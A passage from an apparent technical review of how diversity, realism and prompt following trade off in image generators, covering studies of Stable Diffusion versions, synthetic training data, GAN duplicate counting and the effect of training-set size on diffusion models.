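Newer text-to-image models follow prompts more closely and produce more convincing individual images than the models of 2022. In most comparisons, those with downloadable weights also produce less varied images for the same short prompt. However, class-conditional models, which generate images of a named ImageNet category instead of following free text, have produced more varied images as they have grown larger. Human raters have also judged some newer text-to-image models more varied than older ones.

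### Fronts for four versions of Stable Diffusion

If researchers test each model at only one setting, they cannot tell a better model from one at a different point on the same trade-off front. Astolfi and colleagues avoided this problem by testing four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open diffusion models, at many settings. The versions were 1.5, 2.1, the larger XL, and XL-Turbo, a distilled model trained to imitate XL in far fewer denoising steps. All four were trained on roughly two billion images.

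They scored realism, diversity and consistency, which is how well an image fits its prompt. A language model turns the prompt into questions, such as whether the picture shows a dog, and a second model answers them from the image. The consistency score is the share of correct answers.

Astolfi and colleagues measured realism and diversity both across the whole set of images and for each prompt. For the whole-set measures, they generated one image for each of 30,000 captions from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and computed improved precision and recall with Inception features. For the per-prompt measures, they generated ten images for each of 5,000 captions and compared images using DreamSim, a feature extractor that matches human judgements of similarity well. Diversity is the average difference between the ten images, and realism is how closely each image resembles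 the most similar real photograph for that caption.

The three models with a guidance scale ran at six values of γ from 1.01 to 12.5. Astolfi and colleagues also filtered the images, keeping the 10%, 20% or 50% that best matched the prompt according to an automatic score, or keeping them all. These versions appeared on the fronts:

| Front | Whole-set measures | Per-prompt measures |
|---|---|---|
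| Consistency and diversity | 1.5, 2.1, XL | 1.5, 2.1, XL |
| Realism and diversity | 1.5, 2.1, XL-Turbo | 1.5, 2.1, XL |
| Consistency and realism | mostly XL and XL-Turbo | mostly XL and XL-Turbo |

Realism and consistency tended to rise together, and the newer models did best on both. Diversity fell as either rose. Version 2.1 reached the highest recall and version 1.5 the highest per-prompt diversity, while XL reached the highest consistency, with at least 95% of answers correct. XL did not beat the older models on every quality, so they remain at the high-diversity ends of the Pareto fronts.

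High guidance scales reduce variety, and users often run newer models at them, but the difference in diversity must come at least partly from the trained models themselves. In the sweep, Astolfi and colleagues ran XL at γ = 1.01, which is almost no guidance, and it still did not match the diversity of the older versions.

With Inception features, XL lies far from the front of realism and diversity, but with DreamSim features it is on the front and has the highest realism of the four. Astolfi and colleagues suggest that XL makes smooth images without fine detail when it runs without its refiner, a second model that sharpens the output. Inception is sensitive to fine texture, while DreamSim responds more to content. This explanation is plausible, but the feature space may not account for all of the change, because one plot compares whole sets of images and the other compares images for a single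 caption.

Distillation reduced variety considerably. On the whole-set measures, XL-Turbo was slightly more realistic than version 2.1 but much less diverse. On the per-prompt measures, it was slightly less realistic than XL and also much less diverse. Astolfi and colleagues attribute the loss to the training method, which uses a discriminator as GANs do.

### Models that start from an image

Three other models in the study take a picture as well as text. Stable Diffusion 2.1-unCLIP makes variations of the picture, RDM finds similar pictures in a database of 20 million and also conditions on them, and PerCo compresses the picture to a very short code and reconstructs the picture from it.

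On the whole-set measures, PerCo had both the highest precision and the highest recall, so no trade-off appeared. PerCo reconstructs real photographs, so its images are close to them and equally varied. The trade-off returned on the per-prompt measures, where RDM was the most diverse and PerCo the most realistic. PerCo had the lowest per-prompt diversity of the three models because ten reconstructions of one picture look alike. A model can therefore have high recall over a large set of prompts while producing near-identical images for each prompt.

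Astolfi and colleagues also followed each setting separately:

- Raising γ from 1.01 to 3 gave the largest gain in consistency. Above 7.5, realism mostly stopped improving, and very high values lowered it for every model except XL and unCLIP.
- Filtering raised consistency and realism less than guidance did, and it also cost less diversity.
- Changing how many similar pictures RDM looks up, from 1 to 20, made little difference.
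- Compressing pictures harder in PerCo raised per-prompt diversity and lowered realism, but hardly changed consistency.

### Places and people

Astolfi and colleagues tested whether models had improved equally for all parts of the world, using GeoDE, a dataset of photographs of everyday objects from six world regions. They wrote a prompt for each of 27 objects in each region, such as "a chair in Africa", and generated 180 images per prompt, varying only the guidance scale. Consistency here meant only that the object was present.

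Version 1.5, the oldest model, was on the consistency-diversity front in every region and made up most of the realism-diversity fronts. Africa and West Asia had the worst fronts. XL narrowed the consistency-diversity gap between Africa and both Europe and the Americas, but XL-Turbo lost most of that gain. The gaps between regions were also wider towards the realistic end of the fronts, so turning up the guidance to get more realistic images widens them.

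The gender and racial mix of people in generated images has changed less steadily. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion and used face-analysis software to classify apparent gender and race. They compared the resulting shares with United States workforce statistics. On average, women make up about half of the workforce in these occupations.

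| Version | Images showing men | Shortfall of women against the workforce, in points | Images of people classified as white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 | 56.7% |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 | 57.1% |
| XL | 81.0% | 31.2 | 60.7% |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 | 62.0% |

Version 3 Medium came closest to the real share of women but also had the highest share of white faces, so one number cannot describe how representative a model is. The peak at XL may be partly an artefact of image size, because Gupta and Brown generated all images at 512 × 512 pixels, whereas Adamkiewicz and colleagues say XL needs 1024 × 1024.

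### Training classifiers on generated images

If a model's distribution Q matched P, a classifier trained on its images should recognise real photographs about as well as one trained on real photographs. This comparison tests fidelity and diversity together, without a nearest-neighbour score. Adamkiewicz and colleagues ran the test with open text-to-image models from 2022 to 2025. For each model, they generated 500 images of each of 200 ImageNet classes, using the class name as the prompt and γ = 2, and trained a standard ResNet-50 classifier on the 100,000 images. They tested each classifier on real photographs and on new images from the same generator.

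| Source of training images | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| XL-Turbo (distilled) | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
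| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| 3.5 large turbo (distilled) | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Flux-schnell (distilled) | 2024 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The table has thirteen generators, the number given in most of the paper, but the conclusion gives fourteen. Accuracy falls unevenly with newer models, although Adamkiewicz and colleagues describe the decline as consistent. Without the three models marked as distilled, accuracy is 45.5% for the only 2022 model and averages 30.5% for 2023, 29.6% for 2024 and 17.3% for 2025. The average barely changed between 2023 and 2024, and Stable Diffusion 3.0 was more accurate than both of its 2023 predecessors.

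As the last column shows, a classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures sorts new Qwen-Image pictures almost perfectly, but it correctly classifies only one in ten real photographs. The generated classes are easy to tell apart because each is much less varied than the real class.

Training on images from newer generators also gave worse results in object detection and segmentation. In detection, average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how exactly it locates them, was 20.2 after training on real photographs, 11.9 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 6.5 with Flux-dev and 3.1 with Qwen-Image. In segmentation, where a model marks the pixels of each object, the mean overlap with the correct areas fell from 75.2% for real data to 49.3%, 27.9% and 12.6% for the same three generators. (A summary table in the paper gives 47.6 as the segmentation score for real data, but that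 number is a detection score from another table.) A separate model labeled both the real and the generated images for both tasks.

Models that scored higher on tests of prompt following produced worse training data, as did models with high density and low coverage, measured in CLIP features. Stable Diffusion XL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 had low density and low coverage, which suggests that their images have become less like real photographs as well as less varied.

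Adamkiewicz and colleagues then replaced the class names with captions of two or three sentences, which a language model generated from the real training photographs. Accuracy rose, especially for newer models that had done badly with class names. The effect on density is unclear. According to the results section, captions raised coverage and lowered density, but according to the discussion they improved both, and according to the introduction they led to high density and low coverage. The results section is the most reliable because it describes the measurements directly. It also agrees with the discussion if "improved" means that density fell from a value that was too high.

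With captions, newer models can produce more varied images than they do by default. But users might not get this variety, because the captions came from real photographs and so reflected the variety of the real data. When the researchers wrote only 100 captions per class and generated five images from each, the newer models gained less.

Some of the loss may come from ambiguous class names rather than a lack of variety. "Crane", "drumstick" and "nail" each have more than one meaning, and a classifier can't learn the right one from a generator that always depicts the wrong one. It can learn something from a generator that varies between meanings.

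Fine texture is another weak point. Classifiers that saw only an image's shapes, through an estimated depth map, lost less accuracy from training on synthetic images than classifiers that saw only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Captions hardly helped the patch classifiers. Part of this loss comes from the compression step in many recent diffusion models, which generate a compact code and decode it into pixels. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained on the result, accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%. When the images kept only their fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. Compression damages texture, but it accounts for little of the drop to 9.9%.

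The study used the same guidance scale γ for all models, so it compares only one point on each model's trade-off curve. A newer model might do better at another value of γ, and the results cannot show how far its whole curve has moved.

### Counting the photographs a model can reach

Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, treat diversity as a retrieval problem. They find the training photograph most similar to each generated image, then count how many different photographs they retrieved.

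Suppose a model trained on 1,000 photographs generates 500 images, and each image retrieves the training photograph most similar to it. If the model drew evenly on the whole set, its images would retrieve about 394 different photographs, because some would be retrieved more than once. If they retrieve only 300, the model behaves like one that draws evenly on about 444 photographs, or 44% of the set. A sample of 500 new real photographs would also retrieve fewer than 394, because some training photographs are rarely the closest match to any image. If they retrieve 380, they behave like a source that draws evenly on about 866. The Image Retrieval Score (IRS) divides the model's estimate by the estimate for real photographs, which gives 444/866, or 0.51.

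Dombrowski and colleagues applied the score to class-conditional ImageNet generators, with 50,000 images from each.

| Generator | Precision | Recall | Coverage | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| DiT-XL/2, 256 pixels | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| ADM | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| MAR, smallest | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| MAR, largest | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
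| EDM-2, smallest | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| EDM-2, second largest | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| EDM-2, largest | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

The paper states that no current model exceeds 77% of the diversity of the training data, based on the best score of 0.77. Within MAR and EDM-2, the two newest families, larger networks covered many more photographs while precision hardly changed. The second-largest EDM-2 beat ADM, a model from 2021, on every measure in the table. This is an improvement in both diversity and fidelity, in models that nobody had tuned to please users. LDM and DiT have very high precision and low recall, which suggests that their images came from strong guidance. That would put them at a different point on their fronts.

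The smallest and largest EDM-2 models have nearly the same coverage but very different IRS scores. Dombrowski and colleagues checked IRS by removing classes from a set of real ImageNet photographs. IRS fell almost in proportion to the number of classes removed. Coverage stayed too high when few classes were left, and recall levelled off at about 0.8 even with all classes present.

Still, "77%" isn't a literal share of the data. A generator that Dombrowski and colleagues designed scored 1.51 on faces, or 151% of the diversity of real photographs. Copying the training images would also raise the score, as it does for precision and coverage. The score also depends on the feature extractor. In a small test in the supplement to *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, real ImageNet photographs reached 57% of the training photographs with one extractor and 87% with another, while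 ideal retrieval would have reached 97%. Dividing by the score of real data corrects for some of this, but not necessarily all.

*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares images under the same class labels with an entropy-based score, which reverses part of the ranking. At 20,000 samples, real ImageNet photographs scored 54.2, DiT-XL-2 50.0, LDM 47.9, ADM 22.5 and BigGAN 17.0. ADM was well ahead of LDM on IRS but far behind it on the entropy score. The two studies may have used images made at different guidance scales, but the same conflict appears within Dombrowski and colleagues' own results, where the Vendi score is about 127 for LDM and DiT and 71 for ADM. Strong guidance may be the reason, since Stein and colleagues found that it raised the whole-set Vendi score of DiT-XL-2. Real photographs always had the highest entropy scores, and their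 lead grew with the number of samples. The same was true for MSCOCO captions, where Stable Diffusion XL came closest to the real photographs.

### Models released since 2025

Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurements in *T-DIG*. They asked people to use an image generator and say, in their own words, what they would like to see vary, such as a dog's breed or the time of day. They then scored sets of four images on how much the images varied in that respect, from 0 if they were all the same to 1 if they had nothing in common.

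| Generator | Variety in the requested respect | General variety (DINOv2) | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2024) | 0.211 | 0.338 | 0.801 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 0.202 | 0.343 | 0.831 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B (2026) | 0.143 | 0.228 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 (2025) | 0.124 | 0.209 | 0.889 |

The score is a rescaled Vendi score, so it can be converted to an effective number of images. In the respect people asked to vary, four images from Qwen-Image-2512 are about as diverse as 1.4 completely different ones, and four from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium are about as diverse as 1.6. Both numbers are low, partly because people ask for variation where they have just seen none. The general scores in the middle column do not have that bias, and the newer models score lower there too. The gap is probably real, but its size is less certain, because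 participants wrote about a quarter of the requests while using each model and the four groups of prompts may differ.

The newer models could produce varied images when the prompts themselves varied. When a trained language model rewrote each prompt into four that differed in the requested respect, all four generators scored between 0.35 and 0.40 for variety. Khanuja and colleagues also tried the rewriting on two closed models, GPT Image 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, where it raised variety by 0.27 and 0.20. They report only these gains, not the starting values, so the closed models cannot be placed in the table.

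The main evidence against a general decline comes from human raters. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on 86 concept-attribute pairs, such as apples and their colour. Raters saw two sets of eight images side by side, counted the different values of the attribute in each, and then judged which set was more diverse. Over 24,591 judgements, Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 matched or beat the other models, while the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 did not significantly beat any.

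Albuquerque and colleagues argue that asking about diversity makes little sense without naming the attribute. In a pilot with sets of four images, raters picked the more diverse set 30% of the time when they did not know the attribute and 82.5% of the time when they did. They also criticise earlier work, including the study by Astolfi and colleagues, for using prompts that neither call for variation nor control it. A caption such as "Two planes flying in the sky over a bridge" already determines much of the picture.

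That is a fair objection to using captions, but the prompts of Adamkiewicz and colleagues were bare class names, which leave almost everything about the image unspecified, and the newer models did worse there too. The raters' task also measures something narrower, since eight apples in four colours count as diverse even if every apple sits on the same table in the same light, and the result does not depend on whether the colours occur in realistic proportions. Albuquerque and colleagues mostly work at Google DeepMind, and three of the five models are Google's. The five models include no version of Stable Diffusion, so the study does not directly contradict Astolfi and colleagues' results, but it does show that the decline is not universal.

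### Possible reasons for the loss of variety

Apart from a few small tests, the studies that found a decline all used open text-to-image models, and most used short prompts. Adamkiewicz and colleagues covered 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes. The decline may be smaller with long prompts and in the closed models that most people use.

Researchers have proposed several causes. One is that developers increasingly optimise their models for human preference, and people who judge one picture at a time do not reward variety.

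Data filtering could have a similar effect earlier in the process. If a developer trained only on attractive pictures, the training distribution would be narrower than the world's, and a model that matched it perfectly would still have low recall against MSCOCO photographs. The filtering would have removed the variety, even though the model had learned its training distribution well. Astolfi and colleagues could not test this, because most developers do not publish how they filter their data.

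The emphasis on prompt following may also reduce diversity. A model trained on long, precise captions gets little training on short prompts such as "dog", and it may produce similar images for them each time. This is consistent with the improvement from detailed prompts in two of the studies, and with the finding that models that followed prompts better produced worse training data. However, newer models also differ from older ones in size, architecture, resolution and text encoder, so a correlation across thirteen models cannot identify which change was responsible.

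The evidence is strongest for distillation, because researchers can compare a distilled model with its full counterpart. Accuracy on real photographs fell from 30.5% for Stable Diffusion XL to 10.3% for XL-Turbo, from 28.2% to 15.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 large and its turbo version, and from 19.3% to 16.1% for the two Flux models. But the models in each pair differ in the number of denoising steps as well as in training. Distillation also cannot explain why Qwen-Image, which the study does not list as distilled, did worst of all.

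None of these studies trained the same network several times, changing one thing each time, such as the data filter, the caption style or the final round of tuning, so they can't separate the remaining causes.

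## Does more training data remove the trade-off?

More training data usually brings a model closer to the data distribution P, but in most experiments some gap to real data has remained. The four versions of Stable Diffusion described earlier all learned from roughly two billion images and still traded diversity for fidelity. Dataset size is easier to isolate than most other possible causes, because researchers can train the same network on larger and larger sets of images. The question first became important for GANs, where theory suggested that dataset size might hardly matter.

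### A limit set by the discriminator

According to the original analysis of GANs, training would recover P, given large enough networks, enough samples and enough computing time. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) starts from a later theoretical result, by Arora and other colleagues, about discriminators of limited size. If the discriminator has size n (roughly its number of adjustable weights), training can come within ε of its best possible value even if the generator produces only O(n log n / ε²) different images, where O means "up to a constant factor".

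This is because GAN training compares averages. A fixed discriminator gives each image a score between 0 and 1. Its average score over m randomly chosen real images differs from its average over all real images by roughly 1/√m, so about 1/ε² images bring the two within ε. Matching the averages of every discriminator of size n at once takes about n log n times as many images. A generator that returned only images from that larger sample, at random, would get almost the same average score as the real images from any discriminator of that size.

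The formula does not include the size of the training set, so even a trillion photographs would not help the discriminator detect that the generator was repeating images. The repeated images need not come from the training set, so a search for copies of training images might find nothing.

The theorem shows that such a collapse is possible, not that it happens in real GANs. For a discriminator with a million weights and ε = 0.1, n log n / ε² is about 1.4 billion even before multiplying by the unknown constant, far more than the number of images in any GAN's training set at the time. Arora and Zhang therefore tried to measure how many different images trained GANs produce.

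### Counting duplicates

In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly over one half, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. More generally, a sample of s items drawn with replacement from N equally likely ones contains a duplicate with probability of about 1 − exp(−s²/2N), so duplicates become likely once s is near √N.

1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
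3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any shows practically the same image twice.
4. Repeat with new batches, and find the batch size at which duplicates turn up at least half of the time.

The model then produces about s² different images. (The formula gives 0.72s², so s² is a slight overestimate.) Arora and Zhang applied the test to GANs trained on CelebA, which has just over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and on CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 small photographs in each class.

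| Model and images | Batch size with duplicates half of the time | Estimated number of different images |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| DCGAN with three generators, faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cars or frogs | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN, cats or trucks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Stacked GAN, birds, deer, ships or aeroplanes | 500 | 250,000 |

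DCGAN is an early GAN for images, and ALI adds a network that maps images back to their codes. The duplicate images they generated did not resemble their nearest training images, so these GANs were not simply copying. ALI's million faces are five times the size of its training set, but still few compared with the variety of human faces.

Arora and Zhang also enlarged DCGAN's discriminator while keeping the other settings fixed. The estimated number of different faces rose almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. This fits the theory, although they call the experiment crude.

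The test measures how often two random samples match, not how many different images the model can produce. If a model produced one image 10% of the time and never repeated any other, a batch of 20 would contain a duplicate about 61% of the time, and the rule would give an estimate of 400 different images. The estimate is close to the RKE score with a similarity of 1 for duplicates and 0 for all other pairs, so it depends on both the number of images and how evenly the model produces them.

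Arora and Zhang also don't report running the test on real photographs. CelebA shows only about 11,000 people, so a batch of 400 real photographs contains about seven pairs of different pictures of the same person. Without a run on real photographs, it is hard to know how strictly the human judges identified duplicates. This doubt affects the result for cars and frogs less, since 2,500 is less than half of the images in the class.

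A different fault, poor fidelity, appeared on a much larger dataset. DCGAN learned from about three million photographs of bedrooms, and 43 of 900 generated bedrooms showed the same noise pattern. Among the generated images without this noise, even the most similar pairs looked nothing alike.

### GANs with unlimited data

Experiments on photographs can't show whether a failure comes from too little data or from the training method, because the supply of photographs is finite and nobody knows P. Tang (2020), in *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets*, avoided both problems by using synthetic data points of 1,024 numbers each. One dataset consisted of a few equally common Gaussian clusters. The other was the output of a network with fixed, random weights and the same design as the generator, so a generator with the same weights would make Q equal to P. Tang drew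 fresh real samples throughout training, so the GAN never ran short of them.

After training the generative model, Tang trained a separate classifier, the Judge, to tell real samples from generated ones. If Q equals P, the Judge can do no better than guessing, which gives an accuracy of 0.5. If its expected accuracy is *a*, the total variation distance between P and Q is at least 2*a* − 1.

The GANs did not match P. On the data with three clusters, they produced all three, but the Judge could still distinguish their samples from real ones. They had difficulty even with the simplest version of the second dataset, a single Gaussian that the fixed network made by stretching, rotating and shifting its random input. Making the networks deeper or wider did not clearly improve the results. Training several generators and discriminators together brought Q closer to P, but the two still differed.

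So the training method can miss a target that the network is able to represent, even with unlimited data. It is less clear whether the GANs lost variety, because in 1,024 dimensions a classifier can exploit tiny errors. Suppose Q has the right shape but each of the 1,024 numbers is too high by a tenth of its standard deviation. The shifts add up to a distance of 3.2 standard deviations, so the best classifier can tell samples of Q from samples of the target 95% of the time, even though no sample looks odd and no kind of sample is missing.

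Tang also limited the number of training samples. Smaller sets gave worse results, and more data still helped when the set was already very large. Tang suspects that with few samples the discriminator memorises them and rejects everything else, which leaves the generator without useful feedback. All of these runs used one type of GAN and 100,000 training steps, so a better method or longer training might have done better.

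### Generated images score below real ones

Farnia and colleagues asked whether newer generators have the same shortfall. They compared the Vendi and RKE scores of real and generated images, using equal sample sizes of up to 20,000. Their tables cover three datasets.

| Dataset | Real images, Vendi / RKE | Generator with the highest Vendi score, Vendi / RKE | Generator with the lowest Vendi score, Vendi / RKE |
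|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2,534 / 36.8 | ADM, 2,280 / 29.7 | BigGAN, 1,655 / 26.9 |
| FFHQ (faces) | 513 / 14.5 | StyleGAN-XL, 344 / 10.5 | Efficient-VDVAE, 153 / 7.2 |
| LSUN (bedrooms) | 275 / 11.6 | DDPM, 239 / 9.6 | StyleGAN, 197 / 9.4 |

Real images also scored highest on MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. The pattern held with features from four networks, though a generator tied with the real images in some of these comparisons.

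Sampling controls such as guidance and truncation could account for part of the gap. Farnia and colleagues used images that Stein and colleagues had released, and they do not state the guidance scales or truncation settings. But guidance would not explain the gap for faces, because the latent diffusion model for faces is unconditional and so has no condition for guidance to strengthen. That model scored 295, against 513 for real faces.

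To test the effect of dataset size directly, Farnia and colleagues compared models trained on all or part of a dataset.

| Model | Share of the training set | Vendi | RKE | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL, ImageNet | all | 2,203 | 31.3 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| | half | 1,432 | 20.8 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| | a tenth | 255 | 15.0 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Latent diffusion, faces | all (70,000) | 295 | 10.2 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
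| | half (35,000) | 261 | 9.2 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| | a quarter (17,500) | 170 | 7.1 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Diversity rose with every increase in training data but never reached that of real images. For StyleGAN-XL, the Vendi score fell by 88% while coverage hardly changed, which is consistent with coverage responding slowly when modes gradually disappear.

Two details make the size of the effect uncertain. The text describes the ImageNet subsets in one place as 1,000,000, 500,000 and 100,000 images and in another as the full set, 50% and 10%, which would be about 1.28 million, 640,000 and 128,000. More importantly, the scores in the two full-data rows are almost identical to those of the released images from the published models. If the full-data rows come from the published models, those models may have been trained longer or tuned better than the models trained on subsets, in which case part of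 the drop would not come from having less data.

### How much diversity a finite training set costs

Farnia and colleagues suggest that the gap begins in the training set, because a finite sample is on average less diverse than the distribution it came from. Suppose a distribution has two equally common and completely dissimilar kinds of image, so its Vendi score is 2. Two images drawn from it are equally likely to be of the same kind, with a score of 1, or of different kinds, with a score of 2. The average logarithm of the score is 0.35, which corresponds to a score of 1.41.

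The expected logarithm of the Vendi score provably never falls as the sample grows. This logarithm is an entropy, and entropy is concave, meaning that the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. A set of n + 1 images is the average of the smaller sets made by leaving out one image at a time, so the logarithm of its score is at least the average of theirs. A sample can still score far below the full distribution when there are many kinds of item. With 16,384 equally likely outcomes that have nothing in common, the full distribution scores 16,384, but a sample of 20,000 scores only about 10,200.

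If a generator learns to match its training set rather than P, it should have the same shortfall. The proof is sound, but Farnia and colleagues do not calculate how much of the measured gap this shortfall explains. The comparison uses at most 20,000 images, and for a sample of that size, drawing from a large training set is nearly as good as drawing from P.

A generator that matches its training set perfectly returns training images at random, which limits how many different images it can produce. In s draws from N images, the expected number of different ones is N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^s). For 20,000 draws from ImageNet's 1.28 million images, this is about 19,840, so fewer than 1% of the draws are repeats. For 20,000 draws from 70,000 faces, it is about 17,400.

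Repeated images lower the Vendi score most when no two different images resemble each other, because each repeat then takes the place of a completely different image. In that case the score falls by about 1% for ImageNet and 17% for the faces. Real images do resemble each other, so the actual loss is smaller. The table applies these maximum reductions to the real images' scores, assuming all scores come from 20,000 images.

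| Training set | Different images in 20,000 draws | Vendi score of real images | Score of the copying program | Score of a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.03 million bedrooms | 19,930 | 275 | at least 274 | 239 (DDPM) |
| 1.28 million ImageNet images | 19,840 | 2,534 | at least 2,507 | 2,280 (ADM) |
| 100,000 ImageNet images | 18,130 | 2,534 | at least 2,218 | 255 (StyleGAN-XL) |
| 70,000 faces | 17,400 | 513 | at least 425 | 344 (StyleGAN-XL) |
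| 17,500 faces | 11,920 | 513 | at least 271 | 170 (latent diffusion) |

The inherited shortfall can therefore explain at most about a tenth of the gap between ADM and real ImageNet images. It can explain at most about half of the best model's gap for faces, and almost none of the gap for bedrooms.

The rows for small training sets show that a shortage of data reduces diversity mainly because models fail to learn the variety in the images they have. A program that copied from 100,000 ImageNet images would still score above 2,200, but StyleGAN-XL, trained on about that many, scored 255. Memorisation by the discriminator, which Tang suspects, would explain this for GANs, but the face model in the last row is a diffusion model and has the same problem.

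### Diffusion models that agree with each other

Part of a trained model's error in matching P, called variance, depends on which examples happened to be in its training set. The rest, called bias, is the error that remains on average over many training sets. More data reduces variance, while bias depends mainly on the network and the training method.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, measured the variance of diffusion models without knowing P. They trained two models on sets of face photographs with no image in common, then generated faces from both, starting from the same random noise. With 1 to 100 training images each, the models reproduced their own training faces. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of training faces. With 100,000, they produced nearly the same new face,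 which resembled nothing in either training set.

In this experiment, each model's output barely depended on which 100,000 faces it was trained on. That is a small number for images with thousands of pixels, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues credit the agreement to the networks' inductive biases, the kinds of solution that their design and training favour. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) found a similar agreement with far fewer images. Two models trained on 2,048 celebrity faces each generated nearly identical images early in training, and drifted apart only when they began to memorise.

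Agreement between models is weaker in the finest detail. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compared pairs of models on slightly noisy images of faces, where the models only have to restore small features. The distance between the two models' results was about a tenth as large with 10,000 or more training images as with 1,000 or fewer. The similarity of their denoising directions, where 1 means identical, levelled off at a minimum of about 0.55 to 0.60.

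Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, measure the variance using model information, which is how much one generated image reveals about which of several models made it. It is zero if all the models produce the same distribution. They trained networks of four sizes, from 6.7 million to 83 million weights, on random ImageNet subsets of 10 to 100,000 images, with four separate subsets for each combination.

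Models trained on small subsets memorised the images, and model information stayed near its maximum. As the subsets grew, model information dropped over a wide range of sizes, and the drop began at larger sizes for larger networks. It then fell in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training images, towards a small floor that Pai and colleagues attribute to random differences between training runs and to errors in the estimate. FID was still improving at the largest sizes, and the new images the models generated, which had been blurred, became more realistic.

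Model information I also limits how far a typical model strays from the average of all the models. The probability it assigns to any kind of image differs from the average model's by at most √(I/2) in expectation. If I falls as 1/N, this limit falls as 1/√N, so ten times as much data makes it about three times smaller. More data can therefore reduce variance at a predictable rate. But model information does not measure bias, because a mistake that all the models share does not help tell them apart.

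### Diffusion models tested against a known truth

Detecting bias requires data whose correct answer is known. Kadkhodaie and colleagues generated such images and trained denoisers on 100,000 of them. For one kind of image, made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, the networks' error shrank with the noise at close to the fastest rate that is theoretically possible.

The network did worse on images of a single disk. Five numbers describe each image: two for the disk's position and one each for its size, its brightness and the brightness of the background. When the noise is weak, with variance σ² per pixel, an ideal denoiser removes all of it except in the five directions in which a disk image can change, so its total squared error is about 5σ². The network kept noise in additional directions, and it fell further short of the ideal denoiser as the noise became weaker.

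In another test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every face photograph in the same way. Scrambling loses no information and doesn't reduce the number of training images, but the network did much worse. Its design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. More scrambled faces might eventually make up for this, but the researchers did not vary the number of images in these tests, so the experiments don't show how bias changes with more data.

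*The critical slowing down in training diffusion models* (2026) studies simulated physical fields, whose properties are known. It divides the error into three parts, caused by limited training time, limited data and the finite number of denoising steps. The dataset does not need to grow with the simulated system to keep the same relative accuracy, and the study focuses on training time as the obstacle.

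Some theory predicts that the gap closes with more data. Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion that moves noise to data along smooth paths. *Generative Modeling with Continuous Flows* (2025) shows that it needs at most on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples to reach an error of ε, so halving the error raises this bound 16-fold. The bound applies to networks that can represent the correct solution, so it doesn't cover the kind of bias seen with the disks.

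### Larger training runs

In experiments, the distance between generated and real data also shrinks with more training data. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), larger datasets delayed memorisation in proportion to their size and lowered the best sliced Wasserstein distance reached during training. This distance compares two sets of samples along many random directions, so it reflects both fidelity and diversity. Larger networks memorised sooner but also reached a smaller distance.

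In *Abra*, the largest of these studies, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) at the company Luma AI trained text-to-image models with 60 million to 2 billion weights. They chose the best guidance scale for each model and each metric. FID followed a curve of the form A/C^α + F, where C is the amount of computation, A and α are fitted constants, and F is the fitted level that FID approaches with unlimited computation. To keep improving FID efficiently, the amount of data had to grow much faster than model size.

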